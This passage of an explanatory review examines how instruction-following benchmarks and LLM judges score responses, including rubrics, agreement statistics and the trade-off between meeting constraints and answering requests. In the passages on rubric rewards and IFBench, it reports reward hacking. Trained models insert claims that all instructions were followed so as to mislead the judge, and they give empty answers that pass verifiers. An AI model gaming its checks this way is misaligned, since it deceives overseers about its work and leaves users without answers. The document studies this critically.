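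Newer judges do not agree with people much more often. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 of the MT-Bench comparisons. The best combination of model and prompt agreed with people 71.0% of the time, counting ties. The samples differ, so the gap between 66% and 71% is only a rough measure of progress. People also disagree with one another, which limits how high any judge can score.

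Soumik also concludes that the order of the responses hardly affects current judges' verdicts. That conclusion rests on pairs of identical responses, which even the judges of 2023 correctly rated as ties. Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test, using responses that were similar but not identical, and GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Soumik's result doesn't show that newer judges would pass that test.

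### What a high correlation can hide

Dubois and colleagues validated AlpacaEval differently, by comparing its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.94. It rose to 0.98 when they adjusted the win rate for response length. This is good evidence that a cheap benchmark can reproduce the broad order that millions of votes would produce, but much weaker evidence that it can judge single prompts or rank similar models correctly.

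The formula for Spearman correlation shows why. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings of $n$ models, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If the 38 models were listed in Arena order and each neighbouring pair were swapped (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the new ranking would get all 19 pairs wrong but still have a correlation of 0.996 with the original. At a correlation of 0.94, models can be about four places out of position (root mean square), and at 0.98, about two. It is easy to get a ranking roughly right when it includes models as different as Alpaca 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, but harder for a developer to choose correctly between two versions of the same model.

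Averaging also hides mistakes on individual prompts. Suppose a judge gets 40% of its verdicts wrong at random. A model that truly beats the baseline on 80% of prompts will receive a win rate of about 56%, and one that truly beats it on 20% will receive about 44%. Over 805 prompts, the judge will almost certainly put them in the right order. But two models with true rates of 55% and 50% would receive about 51% and 50%, a gap smaller than the random variation in either score.

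Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern. GPT-4's agreement with people was close to 100% when two models were far apart, but about 70% when they were close, even with ties left out. Human votes can also fail to separate close models. In sample ratings published in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 is about one point ahead of a version of GPT-4o, and each rating has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way.

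If judges and voters make the same mistake, their rankings will still correlate highly. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and concede that internet users may focus on surface features. A judge that favors a confident tone, as they do, will match their ranking better than one that checks whether the answer is true.

### Fluent responses that break the instruction

In the four-prompt example, the kitchen explanation of photosynthesis wins its comparison even though it exceeds the word limit. The win rate doesn't show whether the judge noticed the extra words and preferred the explanation anyway, or didn't notice them.

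A defender could reply that if people prefer the longer response, the 100-word limit can't have mattered much. That is a fair point about Arena, where voters wrote the prompts and know what they were for, although few of them count the words before voting. The reply works less well for AlpacaEval, because the judge model has to infer from the prompt alone how much the limit matters.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test of judges built around this weakness. It has 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers checked every pair by hand to make sure the right choice wasn't a matter of taste, and expert annotators agreed on it 94% of the time.

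The researchers filtered and edited examples from existing collections to make 100 of the pairs, and designed the other 319 to mislead judges. In the largest group of misleading pairs, a weak model answered the real instruction, and the wrong response was a more polished answer to a different but related one. For instance, a judge might have to choose between a plain packing list for a skiing trip, which the user wanted, and a well-organised one for the beach. They then discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

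With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones, where guessing would give 50%. On the largest misleading group, its accuracy was 64.2%. Judges based on ChatGPT and on two open models did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, though for ChatGPT this is partly because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Real prompts will rarely be this misleading, so these scores don't represent everyday error rates. They do show that a judge can agree with people on most ordinary comparisons and still prefer the wrong response when it is better written.

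Judges newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge that wrote its own answer before comparing the two scored 56.57%, not far above guessing. *JudgeBench* mainly tests knowledge and reasoning, however. The nearest recent evidence on explicit constraints is the experiment by Su and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 accepted most of the responses that broke one. But it judged each response alone, and might have done better with a compliant response for comparison.

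The wording of the prompt considerably affects the judge's accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues added a few general rules, including one to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction", GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. It reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own answer and a list of what a good response to that instruction should do, and used both in the comparison.

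## The case for checklists and rubrics

GPT-4 was most accurate on LLMBar's misleading pairs when it had both its own answer and a list of what a good response should do. Rubric benchmarks also use such a list, but someone writes it before any model responds.

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) illustrates this with a prompt for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers. Five reviews must be positive and five negative, each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points must follow. A program could count the reviews and look for the word "CUSTOMER", but it couldn't reliably tell whether the summary captures the key points. A judge that compares two whole responses can consider everything, but it has to decide how much a missing review matters relative to a vague summary. With the paper's eight-question rubric, the judge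 only has to decide whether each condition holds, because whoever wrote the rubric has already chosen the conditions.

Narrower questions seem to help people agree. Three experts evaluated five models' responses to 50 of the InFoBench instructions, first with a rating from one to five and then with the rubric. Qin and colleagues used each set of scores to work out which of two models had done better on each instruction. They measured the experts' agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.28 with ratings and 0.53 with rubrics. The experts already knew the responses when they used the rubric, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity.

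Checklists help judge models too. In *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), experts decided whether each of 100 responses met all its constraints. When GPT-4 checked the constraints one by one, it agreed with the experts on 88% of responses. When it rated overall quality out of ten, with scores above five counted as a pass, agreement fell to 67%. A quality rating is a poor substitute for checking each constraint, even if the judge rates quality well, because a good response can still break a constraint.

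### From criteria to a score

InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 criteria. Qin and colleagues score it with the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), the share of all criteria, pooled across instructions, that a model's responses meet. The calculation is the same as for IFEval's instruction-level accuracy, except that a judge, rather than a program, decides whether each criterion is met.

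Suppose a model responds to two prompts, meeting four criteria out of four on one and five out of six on the other. Three common rules give it very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all criteria | 9/10 | 90% |
| Average the prompts' shares | (4/4 + 5/6)/2 | 91.7% |
| Count prompts with every criterion met | 1/2 | 50% |

Pooling criteria across prompts gives more weight to prompts with long rubrics. InFoBench's harder half has 1,560 of the 2,250 criteria, so it carries 69% of the weight in the score. Averaging by prompt gives every prompt equal weight, but a criterion on a short rubric then counts for more than one on a long rubric. Passing a response only if it meets every criterion suits a user who can't use a response with even one fault.

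FollowBench, which has 820 instructions, controls the number of constraints by adding them one at a time. One series asks for five films, then for Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. Each series has five levels, and the model writes a new response at each. FollowBench's soft and hard satisfaction rates are the same measures as instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, calculated separately for each level. The two rates are equal with one constraint, and the version of GPT-4 that Jiang and colleagues tested scored 84.7% on both. With five constraints, its soft rate was 72.3% and its hard rate was 61.9%.

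A third FollowBench score counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first. If $S_{ik}$ is 1 when the response at level $k$ of series $i$ meets all its constraints, the average over $g$ series is

$$\text{CSL}=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\max_{1\le l\le 5}\Big(l\prod_{k=1}^{l}S_{ik}\Big).$$

A model that passes levels one, two, four and five of a series gets a count of two, because the failure at level three ends the run. GPT-4 averaged 3.3, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that even the best models could follow only about three added constraints. Their other results don't support such a firm limit, since GPT-4 passed most of the prompts with five constraints, and after failing one level it failed the higher ones only 42% of the time. The count is better understood as measuring consistency over a series of related prompts.

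FollowBench can still show something that a win rate doesn't. WizardLM-13B, a small open model, had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than GPT-3.5 (89.2% against 86.3%), but averaged only 2.2 consecutive levels on FollowBench, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5. The benchmark also remains in use. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models on constraints that code can check and used it to test whether the gains extended to other constraints.

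### Criteria that matter more than others

All the scores so far treat a missing bullet point as seriously as a missing answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBench*, address this by marking each criterion as primary or secondary. Their benchmark has 1,000 prompts in Chinese. A response succeeds only if it meets every primary criterion and

$$0.5+0.5A>0.8,$$

where $A$ is the share of secondary criteria it meets. The researchers chose the 0.8 threshold from users' feedback on how satisfied they were with responses.

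One of their examples asks for an introduction to two generations of Meta's Llama models. The content is the primary criterion, and the numbering, word limit and sentence limit are secondary. A response that breaks only the word limit scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83, and succeeds, but one that leaves out required content fails even if it meets all three secondary criteria. Each response meets three of the four criteria, so both get the same pooled score, and both fail under the rule that requires every criterion.

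Because $A$ must exceed 0.6, a response to a prompt with one or two secondary criteria must meet them all. CFBench prompts average about 2.4 secondary criteria, so on many of them the priority rule is no more lenient than requiring every criterion. The rule still raises the success rate over the whole benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the best model in the main results, satisfied every criterion on 69.9% of prompts and succeeded on 78.3% under the priority rule.

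Criteria can also depend on one another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, whose 1,150 prompts combine constraints in several ways. Some constraints apply side by side, as in most benchmarks, while others form a chain of tasks or apply only under some condition. One prompt asks the model to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the description should be in Chinese. In 600 prompts from a large chat service, the researchers found that conditions and nested structures were more common in business and research use than in everyday use.

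ComplexBench accounts for these connections when it adds up the verdicts. According to *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, a response that fails a prerequisite constraint automatically fails every constraint that depends on it. If the one missed criterion in the two-prompt example were a prerequisite for two others, the second response would get credit for three of its six criteria instead of five, and the pooled score would fall from 90% to 70%.

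This seems right when a model picks the wrong branch of a condition and then carries it out neatly, since the user has no use for the result. But a model can also lose several marks for one mistake, even without an explicit dependency rule. Three of the eight hotel-review questions check whether the summary exists, has two sentences, and captures the key points. A model that forgets the summary loses all three marks, while one that writes nine reviews instead of ten may lose only one. That difference comes from how the author divided up the prompt, and a user might well mind the missing review just as much.

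*TOWER* (2024) proposes using GPT-4 Turbo to arrange InFoBench's criteria in a tree and weighting them based on that tree. This avoids the assumption that all criteria matter equally, but the score then depends on a model's judgment of what matters as well as on its verdicts. CFBench's priorities similarly depend on its annotators' judgment. No weighting is neutral, since even equal weights rest on an assumption about what users want.

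### Rubrics written by experts

He et al. wanted people to write both the prompts and the rubrics for AdvancedIF. Experts working for Surge AI, a data vendor, wrote its 1,645 prompts. Each expert also wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, so that the criteria would match what they meant. Other people then reviewed the rubrics, which can have up to 20 criteria each.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Average criteria | GPT-5's score |
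|---|---|---|---|
| One message with at least six instructions | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% |
| Instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% |
| Standing instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% |

A system prompt contains instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. Each score is the share of responses that met every criterion, as judged by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 77.9% over the three types.

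One rubric that He and colleagues used to train a judge concerns a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria include whether the hikes run from shortest to longest and whether the model has replaced two trails from its previous answer. An expert found that one response met six of the criteria but failed the other because its headings were bold but not also italic and underlined. Under AdvancedIF's rule, the whole response would fail. Two of the criteria concern formatting that a program could check, but only someone who has followed the conversation can tell which trails the model had to replace.

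He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had failed at least one instruction. This helps the benchmark separate strong models, but GPT-5 would probably score higher on a random sample of users' prompts. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, which makes the rubrics easier to defend but leaves out a difficulty models often face in practice.

Surge AI's ComplexConstraints (2026) has 75 prompts written by people who do the work described, such as restaurant managers and film producers. The prompts have 1,559 criteria in total, about 21 each. One prompt asks for a weekly staff schedule for an Indian restaurant, with rules about languages, days off, trainees and dishwashers. Some criteria aren't stated in the prompt. For example, a competent manager wouldn't assign employees who observe certain religious dietary restrictions to prepare pork. A general-purpose verifier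 couldn't apply such a rule, and a judge choosing between two schedules might not notice a violation.

Surge AI reports that the best models score below 40%. If a response passes only when it meets every criterion, much of the difficulty may come from the length of the rubrics. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would satisfy an AdvancedIF rubric of average length about two thirds of the time, but a rubric with 21 criteria only about one third of the time. With 75 prompts, a score near 40% would also have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

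Surge AI sells this kind of data to AI developers, and its announcement of the benchmark also promotes a set of 1,000 training examples. So the company benefits if developers believe that older tests are too easy and that more expert-written rubrics would improve their models. The prompts may still be good, since people who hire and manage staff know what a usable schedule looks like. But the announcement doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people, which matters a lot when each response needs 15 to 40 verdicts.

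### How well judges agree with people on single criteria

Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments on the 50 instructions matched the majority view of their three experts on 89% of criteria, compared with 84% for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. GPT-4 took an hour and cost $19.40, while the experts took 24 hours of work at an estimated cost of $1,416. The high agreement and low cost are a strong practical argument for using a judge model, even if it is imperfect.

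A newer study, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found slightly lower agreement. It introduced MOSAIC, a benchmark of marketing emails, reviews and similar business writing with up to 20 constraints per prompt. Programs check the formatting and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges constraints such as tone and clarity. On 250 responses, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The gap suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the judge rather than from vague constraints.

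The published figures measure different things, so they don't form a ranking of judges:

| Study | Judge | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-4 | Single criteria | 89% agreement |
| Purpura and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Single constraints | 0.82 and 0.83 agreement |
| He and colleagues | o3-mini | Single criteria | F1 of 0.723 |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Whole responses | 88% agreement |
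| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole responses | Kappa of 0.77 |

The judge behind the AdvancedIF scores, o3-mini, often disagreed with the human labels, with an F1 of 0.723. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, so it isn't the percentage of verdicts that were correct. An ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick had a much lower F1 of 0.515, and special training as a judge raised it to 0.728.

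High percentages can also be less impressive than they look, because models meet most criteria. If two judges each marked 90% of criteria as met, choosing at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Xu and colleagues found that pairs of recent judge models agreed on 94–96% of criteria, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points. MOSAIC may have a similar problem. On five of the eight constraints that GPT-4o-mini judges, including "avoid contradictions" and "clear purpose", all seven models passed more than 97% of the time. The models may be that good or the judge may be lenient, but either way these constraints barely distinguish the models.

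Errors on single criteria also add up. If a judge is right on 89% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will judge every criterion correctly on only about half of the prompts that have six. Some of those errors won't matter, because the response fails on another criterion anyway. But in Qin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's verdicts gave the same result as the experts' (a win, a loss or a tie) for only 59% of pairs of responses. In most of the other cases, either GPT-4 or the experts found a tie where the other found a winner, and complete reversals made up only 3%. As with win rates, the average over many prompts is therefore more trustworthy than any single verdict.

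Some disagreement comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer. If each of ten hotel reviews must be one sentence long and one review has two, the response fails that criterion under InFoBench's rules. That rule is strict but clear, whereas it is harder to say whether a summary that covers most of the key points has "captured" them. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test for judges that draws on InFoBench and ComplexBench, adds a third label, "partial", for such cases.

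### Who writes the rubric

A rubric is only as good as its author's understanding of the prompt. For InFoBench, one subject expert wrote each instruction and its criteria, and a second had to agree that the criteria were clear and couldn't be divided further. Even so, Qin and colleagues concede that some criteria in the easier half are subjective. One is whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests writing reviews. That question is hardly narrower than which of two questionnaires is better, and two careful judges could easily disagree about it.

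Models can write rubrics much more cheaply than experts can. He and colleagues trained a model on thousands of expert-written examples, then compared its criteria for new prompts with those experts had written. Its F1 was 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. If it missed criteria as often as it added ones the experts hadn't written, it would leave out about one in five of the experts' criteria. The experts' lists aren't necessarily complete, so an extra criterion may sometimes be an improvement. For CFBench, models drafted the checklists and people revised them. Reviewers then rated 93% of a sample as high quality.

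Missing criteria are harder to notice than wrong verdicts because the results contain no sign of them. He and colleagues found one such gap when they used rubric verdicts as a training reward. The model started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge, and no criterion penalised them. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that break off before the end. Probably nobody had thought to write these down because any reader would expect a good response to meet them.

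Judging the criteria together may cause errors of its own. AdvancedIF's judge receives the whole conversation and rubric in one call, and CFBench's judge also receives its full checklist at once. InFoBench's judge answers questions one after another, with the earlier answers still in its context, while MOSAIC uses a separate prompt for each constraint. When a judge receives everything together, a strong impression from one criterion may affect its judgment of the next, or it may overlook an item in a long list. Separate calls avoid this but require far more computation. Judging AdvancedIF's roughly 12,400 criteria separately would take one call for each criterion per model, instead of 1,645 calls in total, and most of those calls would reprocess a long conversation.

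## Does satisfying the constraints mean the request was answered?

A rubric can check whether a response did what the prompt asked, but the verifiers in IFEval and IFBench can give full marks to a response that ignores the request. Critics think this happens often enough to make high scores misleading. Defenders reply that these benchmarks were only ever presented as tests of constraints, and that some constraints would make anyone's answer worse.

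### More constraints met, worse answers

Yoon and colleagues ran frontier models on IFBench. They measured constraint satisfaction by prompt-level loose accuracy, and response quality by the average rating out of ten from three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The judges rated how well each response answered the request, ignoring the constraint. Models that met more constraints tended to have lower response quality.

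One possible explanation is that the models with high constraint scores were worse at ordinary requests. To test this, the researchers also gave models the requests without the constraints, and every model in that comparison received high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, with the largest drops for the models that met the most constraints.

In this experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," met the requirement for exactly five numbers, but the model's rating fell from 9.33 to 2.00. The constraint doesn't justify such a short response, since the textbook explanation of photosynthesis, which contains no numbers, could meet it with one extra sentence giving five measurements. A single example can't show how common the problem is.

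Yoon and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards models for passing verifiers, since that reward doesn't depend on whether the response answers the request.

### What IFBench claims to measure

Pyatkin and colleagues present IFBench as a test of "precise instruction following", which is narrower than helpfulness. There is good reason to measure it separately. Purpura and colleagues criticise benchmarks that combine compliance with task success, because a low combined score doesn't show which of the two failed. A company that feeds responses into other software may also care most about format, since its program can't parse even an excellent answer in the wrong format.

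Pyatkin and colleagues define precise instruction following as performing a task, such as summarization or creative writing, while meeting the constraints, but their benchmark, IFBench, scores only the constraints. This matters because Ai2 describes IFBench more broadly, as testing whether a model can keep track of what a user is asking. A model that responds to a request for an explanation with five numbers has lost track of the request, even if it meets the constraints.

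Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index in June because the test no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, but it still runs the test and publishes the results. Its *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%, and gives the cost, time and number of tokens per task for each model. The page has no measure of whether the responses answered the requests.

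### Constraints that would spoil anyone's answer

If Pyatkin and colleagues' manual check for conflicts worked, every prompt has at least one response that fulfils both the request and the constraint. This makes the test fairer and an empty response harder to excuse.

Even a constraint that a model can meet can make its response worse. One example in the IFBench paper is a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, and the paper acknowledges that the best summary would probably look different. Another IFBench constraint requires the model to pick from a list of options without explaining its choice, which rules out any depth.

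Following a few of the constraints means not answering the request. One requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. A judge who looks only for an answer should give a compliant response the lowest rating. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types require this kind of copying. If all types were equally common and copying lowered the rating on each of these prompts from 9 to 1, a fully compliant model's average would fall by about 0.4 points.

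The judges in Yoon and colleagues' experiment couldn't take any of this into account, because they rated each response against the request alone. Their instructions also listed depth and creativity among the criteria. The best possible 50-word explanation could therefore lose marks for being shallow, even if the prompt had set that limit.

A constraint can lower the quality of the best possible response, which also affects comparisons between models. Suppose every model scores 9 for quality when it ignores a constraint, and the best possible response that meets the constraint scores 7. A model that meets 80% of the constraints, always with the best possible response, will average 7.4, and one that meets 40% will average 8.2. The more compliant model has the lower quality score, although it hasn't neglected any request. We should therefore expect a negative correlation between compliance and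 quality even if all the lost quality were unavoidable. Models also differ in their training and settings, so the correlation can't establish a cause.

An earlier comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues suggests that models differ in how they handle the conflict. They measured how constraint accuracy correlated with a judge's ratings of the answers for four existing models. The correlation was highest for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and they concluded that the Qwen model tended to put the constraint first. All the models faced the same constraints, so an unavoidable loss of answer quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

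### Separating neglect from unavoidable loss

A better experiment would have skilled people write the best response they could to each prompt, constraint included. The same judges would then rate the human and model responses. Let $q_0$ be the rating of the model's response to the request alone, $q_c$ the rating of its response with the constraint, and $q^*$ the rating of the best human response with the constraint. Then

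$$q_0-q_c=(q_0-q^*)+(q^*-q_c).$$

Here $q_0-q^*$ is the drop in quality that even a careful writer can't avoid under the constraint, and $q^*-q_c$ is the further loss the model is responsible for. If a person's explanation with exactly five numbers had earned a 9, only 0.33 of DeepSeek's 7.33-point fall would have been unavoidable. On the prompt that tells the model not to answer, the best human response would also get a 1, so none of the loss would count against the model.

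The comparison should include only responses that pass the verifier, since a model that ignores a constraint also avoids the loss of quality it causes. The human writer might miss a better answer, which would make the estimate of the unavoidable loss too high and the assessment of the model too lenient.

Sometimes the comparison can use another model's response instead of a human one. One IFBench prompt asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a small model passed with a three-sentence explanation that was rated 7. After further training on verifier rewards, it passed with the single word "config", which was rated 1. The three-sentence explanation met the same constraint, so the constraint didn't require a one-word answer.

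Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) automated this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave a model maths problems, coding tasks and questions that require combining several facts, and kept the ones it got right. They then took five constraints from each correct answer, such as its length, its method and some of its keywords, and added them to the prompt. The constraints couldn't have made the task impossible, because the model had already written a correct answer that met them. These tasks also have right answers, so grading depends less on a judge's taste.

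Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, solving 91.4% of the tasks again. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% again, although its instruction-level accuracy on IFEval was 90.9%. In a separate maths experiment with one to 16 required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems again, and a keyword verifier alone would have missed those failures.

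Constraints explain only part of the drop. Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems to make them as long as the constrained prompts, without adding constraints. Six models failed an average of 5.4% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 10.6% with constraints. The researchers call the effect of rewording negligible, but it is about half the size of the effect they attribute to constraints. In some of the other failures, the solution was right but the format was wrong, for example because units were missing, which is a smaller fault than neglecting the problem.

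Open-ended requests are closer to what IFBench uses. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models for explanations and advice while banning commas, bullet points, the word "the" or something equally minor. Ten people blindly rated pairs of responses, one written with the ban and one without. The ban lowered their ratings of comprehensiveness by 17% for Mistral 7B, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the loss isn't just an artifact of using models as judges.

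Next, the researchers had each model answer freely, then rewrite its answer without commas or without "the". The table shows how long the rewritten answers were relative to the originals.

| Model | Constraint given at the start | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral could evidently write long responses under these bans but didn't when the ban came with the request. Qwen recovered less, mainly because it struggled to write without commas. But length is only a rough guide to content, and the rewriting prompt told the models to stay comprehensive, which may have helped by itself. These are small models, and newer ones may do better. IFBench's multi-turn setting, in which a model edits a finished response to meet a constraint, would allow a similar test of current models.

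Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether a judge sees the responses separately or together. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's responses one at a time, the bans appeared to reduce quality by 3.5%. When it saw the constrained and unconstrained responses together, the loss in comprehensiveness was 23.4%. Seeing a fuller answer may make a judge too harsh on the shorter one, but a judge who sees only the shorter one may not notice what is missing. Yoon and colleagues' main ratings came from judges who saw one response at a time, so those ratings may have missed some real losses, even while penalising responses for unavoidable ones.

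Benchmark designers can also reduce unavoidable loss when they choose constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in longer conversations, tried each candidate constraint with 100 different tasks and kept it only if every judge considered it satisfiable in at least 70% of those tasks. This removes many impossible combinations of task and constraint, but a satisfiable constraint can still make the answer worse.

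### Reporting both scores

Reporting a quality score alongside the constraint score would help explain ambiguous results. In May, Ai2 reported IFBench scores of 54% to 59% for the leading Claude models and more than 80% for two Grok models, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the broader Intelligence Index. These scores could mean that the Claude models were worse at following constraints, or that they broke some constraints to preserve the quality of their answers.

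Two separate averages still wouldn't show how often a model meets the constraints and answers adequately in the same response. Suppose it meets the constraints on 60 of 100 prompts and gives an adequate answer on 70. It could have done both on as many as 60 prompts or as few as 30. A benchmark should report this overlap too, because some users need responses that do both. Measuring it requires a judge and a threshold for "adequate", which brings back the subjectivity that Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid. But the verifier's score doesn't have to change, and anyone can still reproduce it.

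Programs can catch some empty responses without a judge. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses "trip wire" prompts, which are designed to trigger a known shortcut. For example, a prompt might ask for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a program checks whether the model has just written the word "title" there. This check takes little compute, but it finds only the shortcuts researchers have thought of, so a search for copied placeholders would miss "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

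Another option is to make content part of the test. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which models write documents from a topic and usually an outline. One task asks for an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships, including a section that traces the tournament's origins. A judge model checks that the section covers those origins, while programs check constraints such as keywords. According to the paper, a response that meets every formatting constraint but isn't a meaningful document scores close to zero. Constraints can still make the writing worse. For example, the same section has to be in German but use the English word "tournament" three times.

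DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.94 out of 1 on this benchmark's tasks with an outline, and its overall score was the second highest of the 17 models tested. The judge is imperfect, with an F1 of 0.73 against human labels, but a model that habitually wrote empty responses couldn't have scored that high. So DeepSeek can follow constraints and still provide content, at least when the prompt spells out what each section must contain, which people who ask for an explanation rarely do.

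## Do scores carry over to new constraints and new wording?

IFEval covers 25 types of constraint, but users write many others and phrase the same constraint in different ways. Developers who quote an IFEval score usually hope readers will take it as a sign of how the model handles all of these. Researchers have tested whether scores carry over by changing the constraints, the wording, or both.

### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

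Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models overfit IFEval, meaning that they have learned its types of constraint but can't generalize far beyond them. Their main evidence is that in 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Since the two benchmarks otherwise work the same way, the researchers attribute the gap to IFBench's constraints being new to the models.

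At least one developer, Nvidia, made training prompts for its Nemotron-4 340B model by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. Such training covers the types of constraint that IFEval tests, even if it includes none of the test prompts.

The gap doesn't prove overfitting, though, because IFBench's constraints are also harder, which could lower scores on its own. Its designers deliberately chose challenging ones. Most people could write a paragraph without commas, but many would struggle to keep two declarative sentences for every question. A good IFEval score also doesn't require special practice, since GPT-4 did well on the benchmark before any developer could have trained on it.

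### Keeping the test fixed and changing the training

A better experiment keeps the test the same and varies what the model is trained on, so test difficulty can't explain a difference in scores. Pyatkin and colleagues ran several experiments like this on a version of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, using verifiers' results as the training reward. They wrote 29 new types of constraint for training that don't overlap with those in IFEval or IFBench.

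In one experiment, the model was trained on all 29 new constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest when the training included all 25, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score. We would expect this if part of an IFEval score comes from familiarity with the tested types. The result isn't conclusive, since scores on a harder test may rise more slowly with any training.

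Leaving all length or all keyword constraints out of training hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out all format or all capitalisation constraints barely changed it. Before this training, the model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints and 82.9% of its capitalisation constraints, compared with 68.6% of its length constraints, so it may have had less to learn about format and capitals. Skill with them could also carry over from other constraints.

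The experiment on numbers tests narrow learning most directly. Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences. The researchers trained the model on one range and tested it on another, for example training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the one trained on the test range alone, and often better.

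A model that had learned to respect sentence limits in general should follow them regardless of which numbers it was trained on. But part of the drop in scores may have a simpler explanation. The training method compares 16 responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If the model normally writes about 15 sentences, all 16 responses will meet a limit of 30, so it learns nothing about limits from that prompt.

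Other results show that training does carry over to constraint types the model wasn't trained on. Training on the 29 new types and IFEval's 25 raised the model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, although the training included none of IFBench's constraints. On IFBench's constraints about words, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. The training thus removed about 59% of the model's failures on the types it was trained on and about 26% of its failures on the types it wasn't.

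IFBench's constraints are new only in a limited sense, because the researchers designed the training constraints to teach skills that IFBench also tests, such as copying and counting. Practice at counting conjunctions probably makes it easier to count pronouns.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the one about overfitting, namely that familiarity raises IFEval scores and that some of what a model learns from one set of constraints helps with another. Because they involve small open models with known training data, we can't use them to determine how much of the gap for GPT-4.1 or Claude came from familiarity and how much from difficulty. They do give a reason not to infer a model's score on one benchmark from its score on the other. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and the one that scored higher on IFEval scored lower on IFBench. It scored 92.2%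 on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench, while the other, which reasoned before answering, scored 88.2% and 54.1%.

### IFBench scores in late 2026

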